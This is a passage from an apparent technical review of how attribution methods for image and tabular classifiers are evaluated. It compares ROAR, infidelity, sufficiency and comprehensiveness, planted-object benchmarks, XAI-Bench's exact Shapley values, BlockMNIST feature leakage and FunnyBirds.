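To address this, they combine the cases. For each pair of methods, they compute the share p of cases in which one beats the other, convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and give each method a score so that the differences between scores match the log-odds. They hope that errors caused by the fill will largely cancel over many cases. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* also recommends ranking methods across many settings, because it found that seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation's settings can be used to manipulate the outcome.

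Four methods appear in the final rankings of both groups:

| Method | Duan and colleagues | Blücher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.32 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 | 0.23 |
| Input gradient | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.22 | 0.35 |

Higher is better in both columns, though the scales differ, and the columns rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. This may be partly because Blücher and colleagues averaged the scores within each of 25 image regions, so positive and negative scores could cancel. When they ignored signs, the gradient multiplied by the input rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Combining many settings can make a ranking stable, but the ranking still depends on which settings the researchers included.

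### Conflicts that better measurement can't settle

Two criteria can also conflict because they ask different questions. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They write this as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. The distribution ν supplies the comparisons ω, ℓ assigns each one a value, and 𝒜 combines the values, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the text without the rationale, and ℓ is the drop in the model's score.

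They rewrite eight published criteria in this form. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model, and the scheme compares outputs from one fixed model.

The worked case has four features, each on or off. With all four on, the model's score is 20, and turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these drops and the attribution map's scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the map's top two features as the rationale.

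| Map | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different map first. The first map predicts every single drop exactly, but features 1 and 2 give a score of only 1 by themselves, so it comes last on sufficiency. Infidelity and sufficiency therefore rank the first two maps in opposite orders. The other two pairs of criteria also conflict.

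Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict because features interact. If the model just added up separate contributions, keeping only a given set of features would add as much to the output as deleting that set would remove, and the two criteria would always agree. Infidelity could still differ from them, because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts come from ambiguity in the explanations, rather than from measurement error or rival concepts of faithfulness. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a highlighted set of words doesn't make a definite claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Evaluators have to choose which claim to test based on how the explanation will be used.

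Their main example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. The split divides responsibility sensibly, but it's less helpful to someone checking their record for errors.

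This account fits the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well. It is less convincing when the tests differ only in fill, because most users have no reason to care whether the tester chose grey or random colours. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference may sometimes be a measurement issue instead.

Meeting their formal conditions also doesn't show that a criterion is good. A reversed version of comprehensiveness, which scores a rationale higher for including words that make no difference to the prediction, would meet all of them. A criterion therefore has to be justified by what it is used for.

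### Planting objects in scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made 100,000 images in which they could control what mattered, by pasting objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A good attribution method should give the object higher scores in the first network than in the second.

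They checked that the networks had learned what the design intended:

| Network | Accuracy on full images | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

These checks are also fixed-model removal tests, but the usual objection that such tests give the model unfamiliar inputs is weak here. The object classifier became slightly more accurate with the grey fill, so the fill alone can't explain why the scene classifier's accuracy fell so sharply.

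Yang and Kim also varied the dog's importance in steps. They trained ten scene classifiers on images with a dog in every bamboo forest, and the number of other scene classes with dogs ranged from zero to nine across the classifiers. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in every class, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this trend closely, while Guided Backprop's barely changed.

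The researchers ran two further checks for false positives. The first tested whether the scene classifier's map gave a pasted object less credit than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and the input gradient did best. For the second, they added a dog-shaped patch adjusted to leave the network's output almost unchanged. Most of the other methods gave the patch much more credit than the original pixels in over 80% of examples. However, the input gradient did poorly at distinguishing the object classifier from the scene classifier, so measures can rank methods differently even when researchers know which features matter.

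The gradient did well on Yang and Kim's false-positive checks but worse than random deletion in ROAR. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the checks average the scores over a whole object, while ROAR depends on the order of individual pixels. A noisy map can highlight the right region but still rank individual pixels incorrectly.

### Calculating the right scores

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses tables of data generated from known formulas. Its library, XAI-Bench, can therefore calculate the exact distribution of any missing features given the others, and use that to calculate the exact Shapley values. With real data, both can only be estimated.

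They scored up to six attribution methods and a random control by ROAR, by the single-feature correlation on the original model, and by how well each method's output matched the exact Shapley values. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and the Shapley ranking, calculated from their published averages. The wine and forest-fire data are synthetic but imitate the correlations in real datasets.

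| Data and model | Single-feature correlation | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial formula, neural network | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Simulated wine ratings, decision tree | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Simulated forest fires, decision tree | 0.77 | 0.77 |

ROAR matched the known answer almost perfectly in one case and hardly at all in another, the wine data. The low correlation for wine is due to SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features. SHAPR matched the exact Shapley values best, at 0.945, but had the lowest ROAR score, 0.549, compared with 0.698 for random scores. Without SHAPR, the correlation for wine would be 0.77.

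Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated. That might explain the wine result. But SHAPR also had the best ROAR score on the artificial formula, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, so correlation isn't a full explanation.

The single-feature correlation gets good results partly because the change that the single-feature test measures is one of the effects that a Shapley value averages. The test and the known answer share an assumption about what importance means, as with GOAR and the coefficients in OpenXAI.

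The exact values also depend on which kind of Shapley value the researchers choose. The library's basic definition is observational, which in the two-copies example gives half the credit to a copy that the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues also provide the interventional version and recommend it for questions about the model itself, such as why it rejected a loan application.

### A digit and an empty box

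Shah and colleagues consider the lack of a known answer a key shortcoming of ROAR. They ran DiffROAR on four standard image datasets, keeping between 5% and 100% of the pixels and averaging five runs. Their controls were random rankings and a linear model's ranking, which is the same for every image. Gradients from adversarially trained networks scored better on DiffROAR than gradients from ordinary ones.

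To check this against a known answer, they built BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same in every image and so carries no information about the class. Gradients from an ordinary ResNet-18 and a simpler network without convolutions highlighted both blocks. Gradients from adversarially trained versions highlighted only the digit.

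Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove that leakage occurs in a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the evidence is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and appears in either x₁ or x₂, while the other input is zero. The model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ always has the right sign. Its gradient is (1, 1) for every image, so the gradient gives the empty input as much credit as the one with the evidence. For the image (1, 0), multiplying the gradient by the input gives (1, 0), which is what a user looking for the evidence would want.

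But the gradient is right about the model, because putting a +1 in the empty position would raise the output. Adversarial training probably reduces the leakage because it teaches the network to suppress this sensitivity, which an attacker could exploit.

BlockMNIST supports DiffROAR's result on input gradients, and most removal tests lack such support. But BlockMNIST covers only one attribution method, and mask leakage may still cause DiffROAR to overstate the success of adversarially trained networks if their gradients trace the shapes of objects.

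### How far known answers carry over

Planted features are usually simpler than the evidence in real data. A pasted dog has a clear boundary and doesn't depend on its surroundings, while the evidence a classifier uses in real images may combine texture, lighting and background. Yang and Kim reasonably argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but passing an easy test is much weaker evidence that it will pass harder ones. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make images with known attribution maps but abandoned the attempt because it worked only with very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex ones.

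Zheng and colleagues' noise-damaged maps don't require planted features, but they help only if the original maps were good. For removal tests on real images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests a more modest aid, reporting every score alongside two others: the score of a random removal order and that of the best order a brute-force search can find. These show how much the score could improve, but not whether the best-scoring order is the most faithful.

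A designer's answer can also describe the data instead of the trained model. This happened with the twelve noise-cancelling features in ROAR's artificial data, and it could happen with BlockMNIST. The square doesn't indicate the class, but a network could still use it to identify which block to ignore. A map that highlighted the square would then correctly show what the network uses, even though it disagreed with the designer's answer.

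The best protection is to check the trained network directly, as Yang and Kim did by removing objects and scenes. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) apply this idea in *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of artificial birds whose body parts the tester can remove one at a time. Removing a part produces a complete new picture, with no grey patch to distort the network's output. Comparing the outputs with and without each part gives a reference for what that network relies on. This reference also comes from a removal test, but the deletions are much cleaner than a photograph allows. It applies only to whole parts, so it can't show which of two maps better ranks the pixels within a wing.
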